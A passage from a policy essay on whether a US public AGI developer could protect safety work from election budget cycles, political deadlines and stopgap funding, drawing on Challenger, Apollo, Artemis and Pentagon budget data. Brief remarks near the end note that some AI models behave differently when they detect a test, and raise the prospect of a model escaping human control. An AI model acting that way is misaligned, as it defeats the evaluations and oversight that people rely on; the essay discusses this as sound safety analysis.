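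American studies tended to find a rise instead of a fall. Klomp's adjustments for single-country and US-only studies turn the negative effect into a partial correlation of about +0.01. He also found more positive effects in countries with large arms industries or serious security threats, and during the Cold War. He had the country data to test the arms industry and security threats for only 109 of the estimates.

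A US public AGI developer might have similar political support. It would buy chips, electricity and data centres from large American companies with lobbyists and employees in many states, and its supporters would probably describe it as a matter of national security. This is some reason to expect that elections would not shrink its total budget. But those suppliers would earn most of their money from training runs and gain less from alignment research. The defence studies measure whole military budgets, so they don't show whether leaders cut safety inspections while protecting spending on tanks.

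### From national budgets to one safety programme

The results of the meta-analyses are partial correlations, which have no units and so can't be converted into dollars for a particular programme, but the EU estimate for investment can. If the public developer in the earlier example, which spends $5 billion a year on safety, followed the European pattern, that spending would rise by about 2.5%, or $123 million, in the year before an election. The 95% range runs from roughly zero to 5%, or about $250 million.

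That is a poor forecast for several reasons. The first is that the safety programme is small compared with the uncertainty in the investment estimate. The standard error is 0.046 points of GDP, or $11.5 billion in the $25 trillion economy that Chessen and Martell's figures for a $100 billion programme imply. Abolishing the whole $5 billion safety programme before an election would be a change of less than half the standard error.

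The categories are also too broad. National accounts now count most research and development as investment, together with roads, buildings and weapons. If managers moved $1 billion from interpretability research to chips for the next training run, total public investment would not change, and neither would the developer's total budget if Congress had given it one lump sum. Rogoff's model is about this kind of switch, and researchers could only detect it with detailed accounts from the developer covering several elections.

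An American president has less control over budget timing than a European government with a secure majority. Agencies started planning in the spring of 2026 for fiscal year 2028, which covers almost all of the year before the November 2028 election. The president's opponents may control one or both chambers of Congress, and would have little interest in helping with a pre-election spending plan. The whole House of Representatives is also elected every two years, so an American budget is never far from an election.

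A budget cycle is a difference between election years and other years. In Rogoff's model, leaders cut investment only temporarily, because voters see the results soon after the election. Alignment research takes much longer to show results. A sponsor who expected no credit for it would have the same reason to underfund it every year, and a study of election timing would not detect the underfunding. US disaster spending may be an example. The imbalance that Healy and Malhotra found between preparedness and relief was an average over two decades, which included five presidential elections and the years between them.

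## Did schedule pressure help cause the Challenger disaster?

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. NASA depended on political sponsors for its goals and money, as a public AGI developer would, and had promised them far more flights than it could manage.

Two official inquiries examined whether that promise contributed to the accident. The Rogers Commission, appointed by President Reagan and led by former secretary of state William Rogers, published its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* in June 1986. The House Committee on Science and Technology published its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* in October 1986. The House committee had authorised the Shuttle programme year after year, so it was partly investigating itself.

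Both inquiries traced the accident to a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to spring outward quickly enough to keep the gap closed. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and Challenger's joints were at about 31°F. In 1985, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had found that an O-ring stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had still not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes.

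### The promise of routine flights

NASA had advertised the Shuttle from the beginning as a way to make space travel "routine and economical", and the savings depended on flying often. If a programme had fixed costs of $2 billion a year, for example, each flight's share would be $222 million at nine flights a year and $83 million at 24.

On July 4, 1982, the day the Shuttle finished its test flights, Reagan announced that it would be the main launcher for military and civilian government missions. Its first priority was to become "fully operational and cost-effective". One early plan had called for a flight every week. In 1985 NASA was projecting 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew two in 1981, three in 1982, four in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. It planned 15 for 1986, but the Rogers Commission doubted that it could have managed them.

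### How the flight rate reached safety work

At nine flights a year, NASA was already short of spare parts. In October 1985 managers at the Johnson Space Center in Houston said they needed $285.3 million for the orbiters' parts and logistics, but they lost $83.3 million of it. Delaying $11.2 million of spending in fiscal year 1986 would have added $32.8 million to the bills for the next two years. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle programme manager, testified that managers had put off such spending for several years running to pay for more urgent work. Technicians therefore took parts from one orbiter to fit another, and each swap risked damaging something. Challenger needed about 300 parts before its last flight, and 45 of them came from other orbiters.

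Astronauts and ground staff were also short of time. NASA's two crew simulators could train astronauts for 12 to 15 flights a year at most. Some contract staff at the Kennedy Space Center worked 72 hours a week or more. On January 6, 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before the scheduled launch of the shuttle mission that preceded Challenger's.

Politicians added directly to the workload when Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson got late places on flights. Nelson displaced an engineer from Hughes, the satellite maker, whom NASA then moved to Challenger three months before its scheduled launch. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at Johnson, told the Commission that his team had complained about late changes, but "the political aspects of the decision are so overwhelming" that the complaints carried little weight. Nelson later sat on the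 steering group for the House inquiry.

Missing spare parts and tired crews are good evidence that the agency was under strain, but they don't explain why an O-ring failed. The more relevant damage was to NASA's safety staff, whose job was to notice problems like the O-rings.

The Rogers Commission described a "silent safety program" because witnesses testified for hours without mentioning the safety staff. Once NASA had declared the Shuttle operational, managers assumed that routine flights needed less checking. At Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, the safety, reliability and quality staff shrank as the flight rate rose. At NASA headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on Shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's head of reliability and quality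 reported to the director who oversaw hardware development.

In 1983 Johnson also stopped requiring the project offices to report most flight-safety problems and trends to the programme's managers. Johnson's safety director later said the old rules were not productive in the operational phase. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times from 1974 to 1978 had already lapsed.

### What NASA knew about the O-rings

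Engineers had been finding faults in the joint since before the Shuttle first flew. The table below lists the main warnings, based on the Commission's history. The rings were a little over a quarter of an inch thick.

| When | What engineers found | What managers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | In a pressure test the joint bent open, when the designers had expected it to close | Kept the basic design, later with larger rings and thicker shims, although engineers at Marshall urged a redesign |
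| November 1981 | Hot gas eroded a main ring by 0.053 inches on the second flight | Did not report it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 1982 | Tests confirmed that the backup ring might not seal | Listed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the vehicle, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Gas damaged rings in two joints | Accepted up to 0.090 inches of erosion, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
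| January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, hot gas got past main rings in both boosters | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A main ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, and gas reached the backup | Marshall imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every later flight |

In 1984 the safety margin for O-ring erosion was about 5%, and a year later the erosion was nearly twice the predicted maximum. The Rogers Commission quoted one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the decisions to keep flying to "a kind of Russian roulette" because each safe flight was treated as a reason to accept the same risk again.

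A safety office with enough time might also have noticed the role of temperature. The managers who met before Challenger's launch compared only flights with damaged O-rings, and those had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the joints between booster segments, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose its temperature cut-off after seeing the results.

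Flights were so close together that NASA held Challenger's readiness review on January 15, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found O-ring erosion on that mission's boosters, too late for the review.

### The night before the launch

NASA called off the launch on January 27 because of high winds and rescheduled it for the next morning, when the temperature was forecast to be about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were worried about the cold, and that evening they held a teleconference with Marshall managers, some of whom were at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

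The managers from Marshall objected. George Hardy, a deputy director there, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not support a 53°F limit. Witnesses remembered him asking, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy told the Rogers Commission that the quotation was out of context. He said his point was that Thiokol wanted to create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one.

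Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA the evidence was inconclusive and recommended launching.

Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. Thiokol normally had to show Marshall that its motors were ready to fly, but that night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and nobody could. Boisjoly remembered the meeting the same way. Feynman pointed out to him that proof was impossible because hot gas had reached the rings on earlier flights without destroying a Shuttle.

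The same reversal could happen at a public AGI developer with a deadline. Evaluators who find something odd in a model usually cannot prove that it will cause harm. Their finding would delay the release if managers had to show that the model is safe, but not if evaluators had to show that it is dangerous.

Nobody from the safety staff was on the call, and nobody told Aldrich or the other senior officials who approved the launch about Thiokol's objections. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House committee agreed that Marshall should have told them but found no evidence that the outcome would have been different. It instead blamed years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, who already had enough information to act. Thiokol and Marshall had briefed headquarters on the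 O-ring erosion in August 1985, and NASA kept flying during a planned 27-month repair programme.

The House committee probably had the better argument about the years before the launch. The Commission itself found that the August briefing should have led NASA to fix the problem before the next flight. The Commission may still be right about the night before the launch, because that briefing had not warned headquarters about cold weather. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that journalists and academics mostly repeated the Commission's view that the main problem was bad communication. Marshall's director, William Lucas, rejected even that criticism, saying "I do not view the process to be flawed," according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

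### Who created the pressure?

There is strong evidence that the flight rate put pressure on NASA. The two inquiries agreed that it did, citing budgets, staffing figures and training schedules as well as testimony. The House Committee on Science and Technology said the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It also found that engineers had recognised the O-ring problem early enough to fix it, but that meeting schedules and cutting costs had taken priority over safety.

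NASA's contracts added to the pressure. The company that prepared the Shuttle for launch could earn an incentive fee of up to 14% of its contract's value for low costs and for safe launches and landings. A separate fee for its safety record was worth at most 1%. Thiokol's fee, probably about $75 million, depended on costs. But Thiokol faced penalties both for late deliveries and for an accident caused by its boosters, so its financial interest in launching was not clear-cut. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation "to accommodate a major customer".

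Political sponsors were only partly responsible for the flight rate. NASA had been selling the Shuttle as cheap and routine long before Reagan made that national policy, and it published the projection of 24 flights itself. The Commission also blamed the agency's "can-do" attitude, which led it to take on extra work such as rescuing stranded satellites. But the House committee, chaired by the Democrat Don Fuqua, accepted that Congress and the administration had helped to create the pressure. They had jointly decided that the Shuttle should launch most of the non-communist world's satellites at a competitive price, and had mostly failed to see how this was affecting safety. The admission is somewhat more credible because the committee was criticising its own record.

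Some people suspected that the White House had pressed for the launch. Reagan was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, and a rumour spread that he planned to speak live to the crew, which included the teacher Christa McAuliffe. The Commission questioned everyone who had a key role in the launch decision, and all of them swore that nobody outside had intervened. It found no evidence that a live call was planned. NASA did not schedule such calls in the first 48 hours of a flight, and none of the three live broadcasts on the crew's schedule was connected with the speech.

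This is fairly good evidence, though much of it comes from people who had reason to deny outside pressure, and the president had appointed the investigators. The details of the crew's schedule are harder to dismiss than the denials. The other evidence of schedule pressure doesn't depend on the White House having called anyone. Mulloy was worried about waiting until April because NASA had a year of launches to get through. A president who announced a target for new AI models could affect a laboratory's decisions in the same way without ever contacting its managers.

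### Did NASA simply get used to the damage?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the accident, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to see O-ring damage as normal, which she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the idea that managers knew the launch was unsafe and went ahead to protect the schedule. Her account of the teleconference is still influential, and *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, builds its discussion around it.

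In her account, engineers repeatedly found unexpected damage and formally recognised it as a risk. Each time, they studied it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and officially accepted the risk. The Shuttle then flew safely, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Nobody had to break a rule, and even the waivers, which looked like misconduct to outsiders, were part of NASA's normal procedure.

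Much of the Commission's evidence fits this account. The first erosion came in 1981, when NASA flew twice, and managers were accepting it well before the flight rate reached nine a year. Mulloy did not try to hide the damage from his reviewers. After the cold launch in January 1985, he asked for a summary of every case of O-ring erosion. The briefing was 18 pages long at Marshall, but the version that reached headquarters was one page and did not mention temperature. Vaughan called this kind of loss structural secrecy, meaning that information is lost as it moves up a large organisation even when nobody intends to conceal it. Boisjoly himself testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly in normal conditions.

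Vaughan also explained the teleconference differently. Managers at Marshall routinely challenged contractors' arguments, and both sides expected numbers. Boisjoly had photographs of blackened grease and limited test results, but he couldn't quantify his concern when the managers asked. One of the flights with hot gas past a main ring had launched at 75°F, which seemed to contradict him. His technical case looked weak to the managers, so they may have sincerely believed they were following the evidence.

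Her account is less convincing on the reversed burden of proof. Lund and Boisjoly both said that Marshall usually demanded proof that the motors were ready, so the reversal was not just NASA's normal rigour. Other evidence also suggests that people knew about the schedule and acted on it. According to two Shuttle managers, NASA approved the 1983 waiver of the backup rule so that the next mission could fly less than a week later, although the official who signed it denied any connection. In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, although it was still unsolved. When Rogers asked Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it."

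The two explanations conflict mostly over what managers were thinking. Vaughan accepted that NASA was under pressure to launch, but she argued that the pressure had become so routine that people no longer noticed it affecting their decisions. If so, pressure would help explain why the standards only loosened. Accepting another few hundredths of an inch of erosion caused no trouble that month, while grounding the fleet would have upset the military, commercial customers and Congress.

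No one can be sure how much difference a slower schedule would have made, because the joint was faulty from the beginning and NASA had chosen Thiokol largely for its low costs. Schedule pressure probably mattered more in the four years when NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings than in the final half-hour of private discussion at Thiokol. With fewer flights to prepare, NASA could have kept its safety staff and finished studying one mission before approving the next. It might also have been able to ground the fleet without breaking its promises. The House committee wanted the head of NASA's new safety office to be able to stop all mission planning, as well as individual flights. The reforms after Challenger did not prevent NASA from losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003.

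A public AGI developer could repeat the pattern with its safety thresholds. Suppose its rules forbid releasing a model that helps with more than 5% of dangerous requests in a test. One model reaches 6%, managers study the failures and approve it, and nothing bad happens. The next reaches 8%, which is only slightly worse than a model that has caused no harm. Each step could look reasonable to honest people, especially if the president had promised the next release by a certain date.

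## Can a public agency meet a political deadline safely?

NASA was working to an ambitious schedule before it lost Challenger, and again in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry while managers were trying to finish a stage of the International Space Station by February 2004. These accidents are weaker evidence against political deadlines than they seem, because people study these programmes for having ended in disaster. That selection bias can make schedule pressure look like a cause of accidents even if it is also common in programmes that avoid them.

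Suppose there are 50 large engineering programmes, 40 of them with tight deadlines, and one in ten has a serious accident regardless of schedule. Investigators will look into five accidents and find a tight deadline in four of them. They will probably blame the deadlines, even though programmes without tight deadlines were just as dangerous. They would have to look at the 45 programmes that had no accident, 36 of which also had tight deadlines, to discover the mistake.

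A fairer test is to start with the deadline and look at what happened next. The two clearest cases are the American programmes to land astronauts on the Moon.

### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade. By then NASA had launched one American into space, on a 15-minute flight. By one often-repeated account, its administrator, James Webb, took his engineers' cost estimate of around $10 billion and roughly doubled it before passing it on. Apollo cost about $25 billion, and Congress funded it. NASA's spending peaked in 1966 at about $5.9 billion, or 4.4% of the federal budget.

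On January 27, 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their capsule on the launch pad as they rehearsed the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, due in less than four weeks. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, and its nylon netting and some other materials burn fiercely in oxygen. The hatch opened inward and took at least 90 seconds to remove. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket had no fuel in it.

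The Apollo 1 review board never identified the spark that started the fire, but it found signs of haste. The manufacturer, North American Aviation, had delivered the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers later issued another 623 change orders. Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, had complained to the company about late and poor work more than a year before the fire. The deadline probably contributed but was not the only cause. NASA had used pure oxygen in its two earlier capsules without a fire, and it seems to have grown used to the risk, much as it later did with the shuttle's O-rings.

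No American flew in space for the next 20 months. Engineers gave the capsule a hatch that opened outward in seconds, removed much of the flammable material and mixed nitrogen into the cabin air on the launch pad. Meanwhile NASA launched three uncrewed test flights, including the first two of the Saturn V rocket, so the halt delayed the landing by much less than 20 months. Apollo 7 carried a crew in October 1968, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, a little over five months before the deadline.

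NASA took large risks even after the fire. On the second Saturn V flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook badly, two engines shut down early and a third failed to restart. NASA worked on the faults and put three men on the next Saturn V. That flight, Apollo 8, went around the Moon in December, partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because officials feared that the Soviet Union might get there first. Apollo 8 therefore flew without a lander, so its crew had no lifeboat like the one that saved the Apollo 13 crew after an oxygen tank exploded in 1970.

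Five Apollo crews flew through the first landing, and all of them came home. If each flight had carried a 5% chance of losing its crew, all five crews would still have returned 77% of the time (0.95^5). At 10%, they would have returned 59% of the time. Apollo therefore shows that an agency can meet a political deadline, but it is weak evidence that the agency did so safely.

Jared Isaacman, NASA's current administrator, is more optimistic. He praised the agency that went from the end of Apollo 7 to the landing of Apollo 11 in nine months, and rejected the idea that "more time, more money, and flying less somehow make our work safer" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). He has a point about flying, because each mission from Apollo 7 to Apollo 10 tested something the landing needed. But those nine months followed a 20-month halt and several years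 of very high spending.

### Artemis

In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to return astronauts to the Moon by 2024, four years earlier than planned. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts that Congress set up after the Apollo fire, urged policymakers and NASA not to cut corners, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Safety Panel Stresses Risk Reduction In Moon Sprint*. The panel had already asked for a "compelling reason" to keep working towards a crewed flight of the new Moon rocket in 2021, when NASA's own analysis made that date look unrealistic, according to Popular Science's *NASA May Be Cutting Corners On Safety Of Mars Rocket And Capsule*. The rocket's first crewed flight took place in 2026.

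Artemis, NASA's new programme, never had Apollo's level of funding. For fiscal year 2021 NASA asked for about $3.4 billion to develop lunar landers, and Congress provided $850 million. NASA then hired one lander company, SpaceX, although it had wanted two. NASA's whole budget was $24.8 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to its inspector general's *2025 Report on NASA's Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026). That is well under half a per cent of federal spending. The landing date slipped to 2025, then 2026, 2027 and 2028, partly because of money and partly because the landers and spacesuits took longer to develop than NASA had expected.

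The best evidence of caution is NASA's response to a damaged heat shield. Artemis I flew around the Moon without a crew in late 2022. During re-entry, gases trapped in the shield's outer layer built up and cracked it, and charred pieces broke off. NASA decided to use the same design on the crewed Artemis II, but with a gentler re-entry path.

NASA accepted unexpected damage and flew again, as it had with the O-rings, but this time it spent about two years finding the cause, ran more tests, changed the flight to reduce the strain on the heat shield and accepted delays to every later mission. NASA OIG thought the plan was technically feasible but complex, and warned that it left the heat shield risk unresolved for Artemis III. NASA also gave up a launch date in March 2026 to repair a helium fault in the rocket. Artemis II flew in April, 40 months after Artemis I, a gap about twice as long as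 the halt after the Apollo fire. Its four astronauts flew around the Moon and came home safely. NASA did not rush the decision about the shield, though one safe return does not prove that the decision was right.

The landing is a harder test of whether NASA can meet a deadline safely. In its February 2026 annual report, the panel concluded that NASA could not carry out Artemis III, then the landing mission, "with appropriate margins of safety", according to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*. It objected to the "stacking of firsts", because the mission would have been the first to use the new lander and spacesuits and the first to land near the lunar south pole. *NASA Safety Panel Warns of "High Risk" for Artemis III* also reports that the panel worried schedule pressure would override work to reduce risk.

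Two days after the panel published its report, Isaacman turned Artemis III into a rehearsal in Earth orbit and moved the landing to Artemis IV, in 2028. He suggested that the timing was a coincidence. Either way, NASA was willing to change the mission when its advisers thought the plan was too dangerous.

NASA has been less willing to change the date. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* that Isaacman is determined to land astronauts before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China gets there. On October 22 the panel said it would recommend re-examining Artemis IV too. The lander has to refuel in space, which nobody has done with its type of supercold fuel. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, had heard that this would take 22 launches, though SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, says six to eight.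 NASA is asking for one uncrewed landing followed by an engine restart, but not for a demonstration that the lander can take off and return to lunar orbit, as it would have to do with astronauts aboard.

SpaceX plans its uncrewed landing for late 2027, which leaves about a year to find and fix any problems before a crewed landing in 2028. NASA needed about two years just to understand the heat shield problem. The schedule has little slack, because Artemis III is already about three months late. Sauers (2026), in *Artemis III delays could threaten landing on the moon in 2028*, quotes Isaacman calling a launch in summer 2027 the "best-case scenario".

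NASA's auditors share some of the panel's worries. NASA OIG's *Artemis Lander Program Faces Schedule Delays and Unmitigated Crew Safety Risks* credits the agency with controlling contract costs and trying to prevent hazards, but finds gaps in NASA's testing and in its analysis of how a crew might survive an emergency. NASA would not be able to rescue astronauts stranded on the Moon. Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* (2026) notes that this was also true of Apollo.

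Meanwhile NASA has lost many of the people who would catch mistakes. Its workforce fell from over 18,000 in 2023 to roughly 14,000 in July 2025, according to its Office of Inspector General. About 83% of its facilities are past their designed lifespan, and it has put off more than $4.1 billion of maintenance. The auditors blame funding that favours missions over the staff and buildings that support them. NASA made a similar choice in the 1980s when it put off buying spare parts for the Shuttle.

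### Is the problem the date or the money?

Apollo had a firm date and plenty of money, while the Shuttle had ambitious targets and too little money. The Shuttle's budget also shrank, after inflation, in the decade before the Columbia accident. A fixed date may do the most harm when the budget is too small to meet it. If a test campaign needs 100 engineers for 12 months but the budget pays for only 75, the agency can either take 16 months or keep the date and do three-quarters of the testing.

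The table adds three cases. In 1964, the Soviet government ordered a Moon landing, with a budget that was much smaller than NASA's by most estimates. In the commercial crew programme, NASA pays companies to fly astronauts to the space station. The station itself has had no comparable deadline since its assembly ended, but its budget has been shrinking.

| Programme | Date | Money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
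| Apollo | Firm | Ample | Three deaths in 1967, a long halt, then a landing on time |
| Soviet Moon landing | Firm at first | Short | Engineers never test-fired the rocket's whole first stage on the ground, and all four launches failed |
| Shuttle before Challenger | Promised flight rate | Short | Seven deaths |
| Shuttle before Columbia | Firm | Short | Seven deaths |
| Commercial crew | Slipped by years | Short in the early years | No deaths, but a serious mishap in 2024 |
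| Artemis | Slipped repeatedly | Short | No deaths so far |
| Space station in 2025 | None comparable | Cut | Panel warned of thin safety margins |

NASA's commercial crew program is a useful comparison because the agency's safety advisory panel expected trouble. SpaceNews quoted the panel's concern that "schedule or budget pressure — or both" would lead managers to accept too much risk. The first test flights were due in 2017, but SpaceX didn't fly its first crew until 2020, and Boeing until 2024. Boeing's capsule lost several thrusters near the station, and NASA brought its two astronauts home in a SpaceX capsule. The delays allowed more time for testing, but Boeing's capsule still had dangerous faults.

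The table broadly supports the hypothesis. All three programmes that combined a tight budget with a firm date or a promised rate ended badly, and nobody died in the two where the date slipped. But the Apollo fire happened when NASA's yearly appropriation was only about 5% below its peak, so money did not prevent that accident, though it did let NASA pause crewed flights for 20 months and still meet its deadline.

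The space station is a second problem for the hypothesis. According to SpaceQ, the panel thinks budget cuts have pushed the station "to the brink of safe operations", with fewer supply ships, spare parts and staff. That would mean a shortage of money can be dangerous even without a deadline.

Seven cases cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true. Investigators studied two of them to find the causes of a disaster, which raises the selection problem again, and NASA ran six of the seven, so they share managers, habits and contractors. It is also hard to judge how firm a date was without being influenced by the outcome. If NASA had tried to land in 2024 and killed a crew, the 2024 date would now look firm. Some of the Artemis delays happened because the hardware was not ready, not because NASA chose to wait. The hypothesis is plausible enough to be worth planning around, but it would be a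 poor basis for predicting whether a particular programme will fail.

### What carries over to an AI developer

A president could set a date for AGI as easily as Kennedy did for the Moon. Delays would be less obvious, though. Anyone could see NASA roll the Artemis II rocket back to its hangar, and the safety panel discusses the agency's tests at public meetings. A public AGI developer could hold back a model for three months without outsiders noticing, as long as nobody had announced a release date, which makes it easier to be cautious. But it could also secretly drop a test or use the model internally long before release. If a president promised a date, any delay would become public, while shortcuts might stay hidden.

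Evaluators would also have less to measure against. NASA required companies to keep the estimated chance of losing a crew on a space station mission below 1 in 270. The estimate is rough, but engineers can calculate the loads on a part and test it until it breaks. Precourt could point to a missing test of the lunar lander because the crew clearly has to get off the Moon. For AI, evaluators can count how often a model helps with dangerous requests, but nobody knows what score would show that a much more capable model is safe. Unlike spacecraft parts, some models also behave differently when they detect a test. Without an agreed standard, a manager under pressure can more easily decide that a result is good enough. A standard doesn't guarantee safety either, since NASA waived its own rule requiring a backup for the O-rings.

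Astronauts volunteer and know a good deal about the risks. When they die, the programme stops, Congress holds hearings and managers lose their jobs, so the agency has strong reasons to prevent the next accident. A failure at an AGI developer would mostly hurt people who had no say in the launch, including people in other countries. If a model made fraud slightly easier, it might take years to trace the harm back to the developer, and the sponsors who set the deadline could have left office by then.

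NASA could learn from the Apollo fire because, although it killed three people, the rest of the programme was still able to rebuild the capsule. If a model escaped human control or helped someone make a biological weapon, the first accident might be too large to learn from in this way. This is probably the strongest reason not to take comfort from Apollo, because a developer that expects to fix its standards after the first disaster is relying on that disaster being small.

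Rivals also affect whether an agency can pause, and NASA was lucky in 1967. Three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of Soyuz 1 failed, and the Soviet Union flew no crew for 18 months. Both sides were therefore repairing their spacecraft at the same time. AI companies now replace their best models every few months, so a developer that stopped for 20 months while its rivals continued would fall several generations behind. Its sponsors would probably not tolerate that, especially if they thought a foreign government might build AGI first. Losing a race to AGI might harm a country far more than the loss of prestige from losing the race to the Moon, depending on who wins and whether their system is safe. A sponsor who refused to pause would therefore not necessarily be reckless.

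During a pause, an AGI developer could hold back its newest model while its staff studied the fault and customers used older ones, much as NASA kept building and testing rockets after the fire. It would still need funding throughout. At $100 billion a year, the budget Chessen and Martell's figures imply, running the developer for 20 months would cost about $167 billion. Congress cut NASA's appropriation by about 8% in the budget year after the fire but kept Apollo going. A public AGI developer that paused for 20 months would have to get at least one yearly budget through Congress, and more likely two, without releasing a new model.

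## What do yearly budget fights do to long safety programmes?

Congress rarely passes its yearly budgets on time. The Pentagon avoided stopgap funding laws, called continuing resolutions, in only four of the past 49 fiscal years, according to *Defense Budget* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. From 2011 to 2025, the Pentagon ran on stopgap funding for an average of about four months a year.

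A late budget can harm a safety programme even if Congress eventually provides every dollar. Suppose a developer's safety budget is $400 million this year, and Congress intends to double it to $800 million but passes the new budget six months late. In the first half of the year, the safety team can spend $200 million at the old rate. It then has six months to spend the other $600 million, three times as fast, but it can't hire good researchers or open a test centre at that speed. If the appropriation lasts one year, the team loses whatever it has not committed by September 30.

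Congress usually gives the Pentagon two years to commit its research money. That would remove the rush in September, but the safety team would still have waited six months to grow.

### What agencies cannot do under a stopgap

The stopgap rule against new projects, known as "no new starts", also stops agencies from resuming projects that had no money the year before. Under a stopgap, agencies must take only the most limited funding action that keeps existing work going. Congress can add exceptions, known as anomalies, which agencies request from the president's budget office. The budget office generally intends them for programmes that would otherwise shut down, deteriorate badly or become very hard to carry out, so a new evaluation centre might not qualify.

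The rule could hurt safety work more than most other research, because each generation of models may bring new dangers. A team that already tests for jailbreaks could continue, but a new team to study a hazard first seen in last summer's model might have to wait until spring.

Agencies also put off hiring. In 2013 GAO reported that all six agencies it had studied delayed hiring or contracts during stopgaps. In GAO's *Budget Issues* (2018), a Food and Drug Administration official said that late hiring and training had affected the agency's ability to carry out some inspections. When the full budget arrives, an agency may have too little time left to hire, so it buys less important things that it can get quickly.

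The best figures on how common these problems are come from GAO's 2026 report, which surveyed 74 Pentagon acquisition programmes about fiscal years 2022 to 2024. Thirty-six reported schedule problems, such as late contracts or deliveries, while 33 reported little or no effect. The sample was not representative, and respondents were judging a practice that Pentagon leaders often complain about.

According to GAO's spending data, the Pentagon had committed about 41% of its research and testing money by the end of March in years with three months or less of stopgap funding, compared with 31% in years with more. Day-to-day operating money barely differed, at 46% and 45%. So stopgaps seem to slow research and purchasing while salaries and routine work continue. GAO warned that it could not separate the effect of the stopgaps from other differences between the years, such as new priorities or leaders.

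Delay can also make work more expensive. Officials at Joint Base San Antonio in Texas listed 13 building and repair projects that stopgap funding had delayed in fiscal year 2024. The government had estimated their cost at $20.4 million, but the contracts came to $33.8 million, 66% more. The cost of a fire alarm upgrade rose 276%, from about $432,000 to $1.6 million.

The 66% increase probably overstates the cost of delay. A single repair to a dormitory's cooling system accounts for about two-thirds of the increase, and the other 12 projects together cost 32% more than their estimates. GAO also didn't compare these projects with ones that went ahead on time, so some of the increase may come from poor estimates.

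The base's managers still had to choose what to fund first, and they gave long-lasting improvements lower priority. They kept repairing old air-conditioning systems that they would otherwise have replaced. From 2013 to 2023, the military services committed 40% of their money for maintaining and modernising buildings in the last quarter of the year, compared with 28% of other operating money. An AI safety team on a stopgap budget might similarly keep running its old tests on each new model and put off the interpretability research that could replace them.

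### When the money stops

During the 43-day shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, the Trump administration sent layoff notices to thousands of employees, Heckman (2026) reports in *Shutdown mass-layoff policy rescinded as part of settlement with unions*. Staff furloughed without pay could not be sure of being paid later, because the administration disputed its duty to enforce a law requiring back pay, as Nextgov's *Shutdown furloughs will permanently cost the economy at least $7 billion* (2025) notes. A public developer's safety researchers would face the same uncertainty, and many could probably earn far more at a private AI company.

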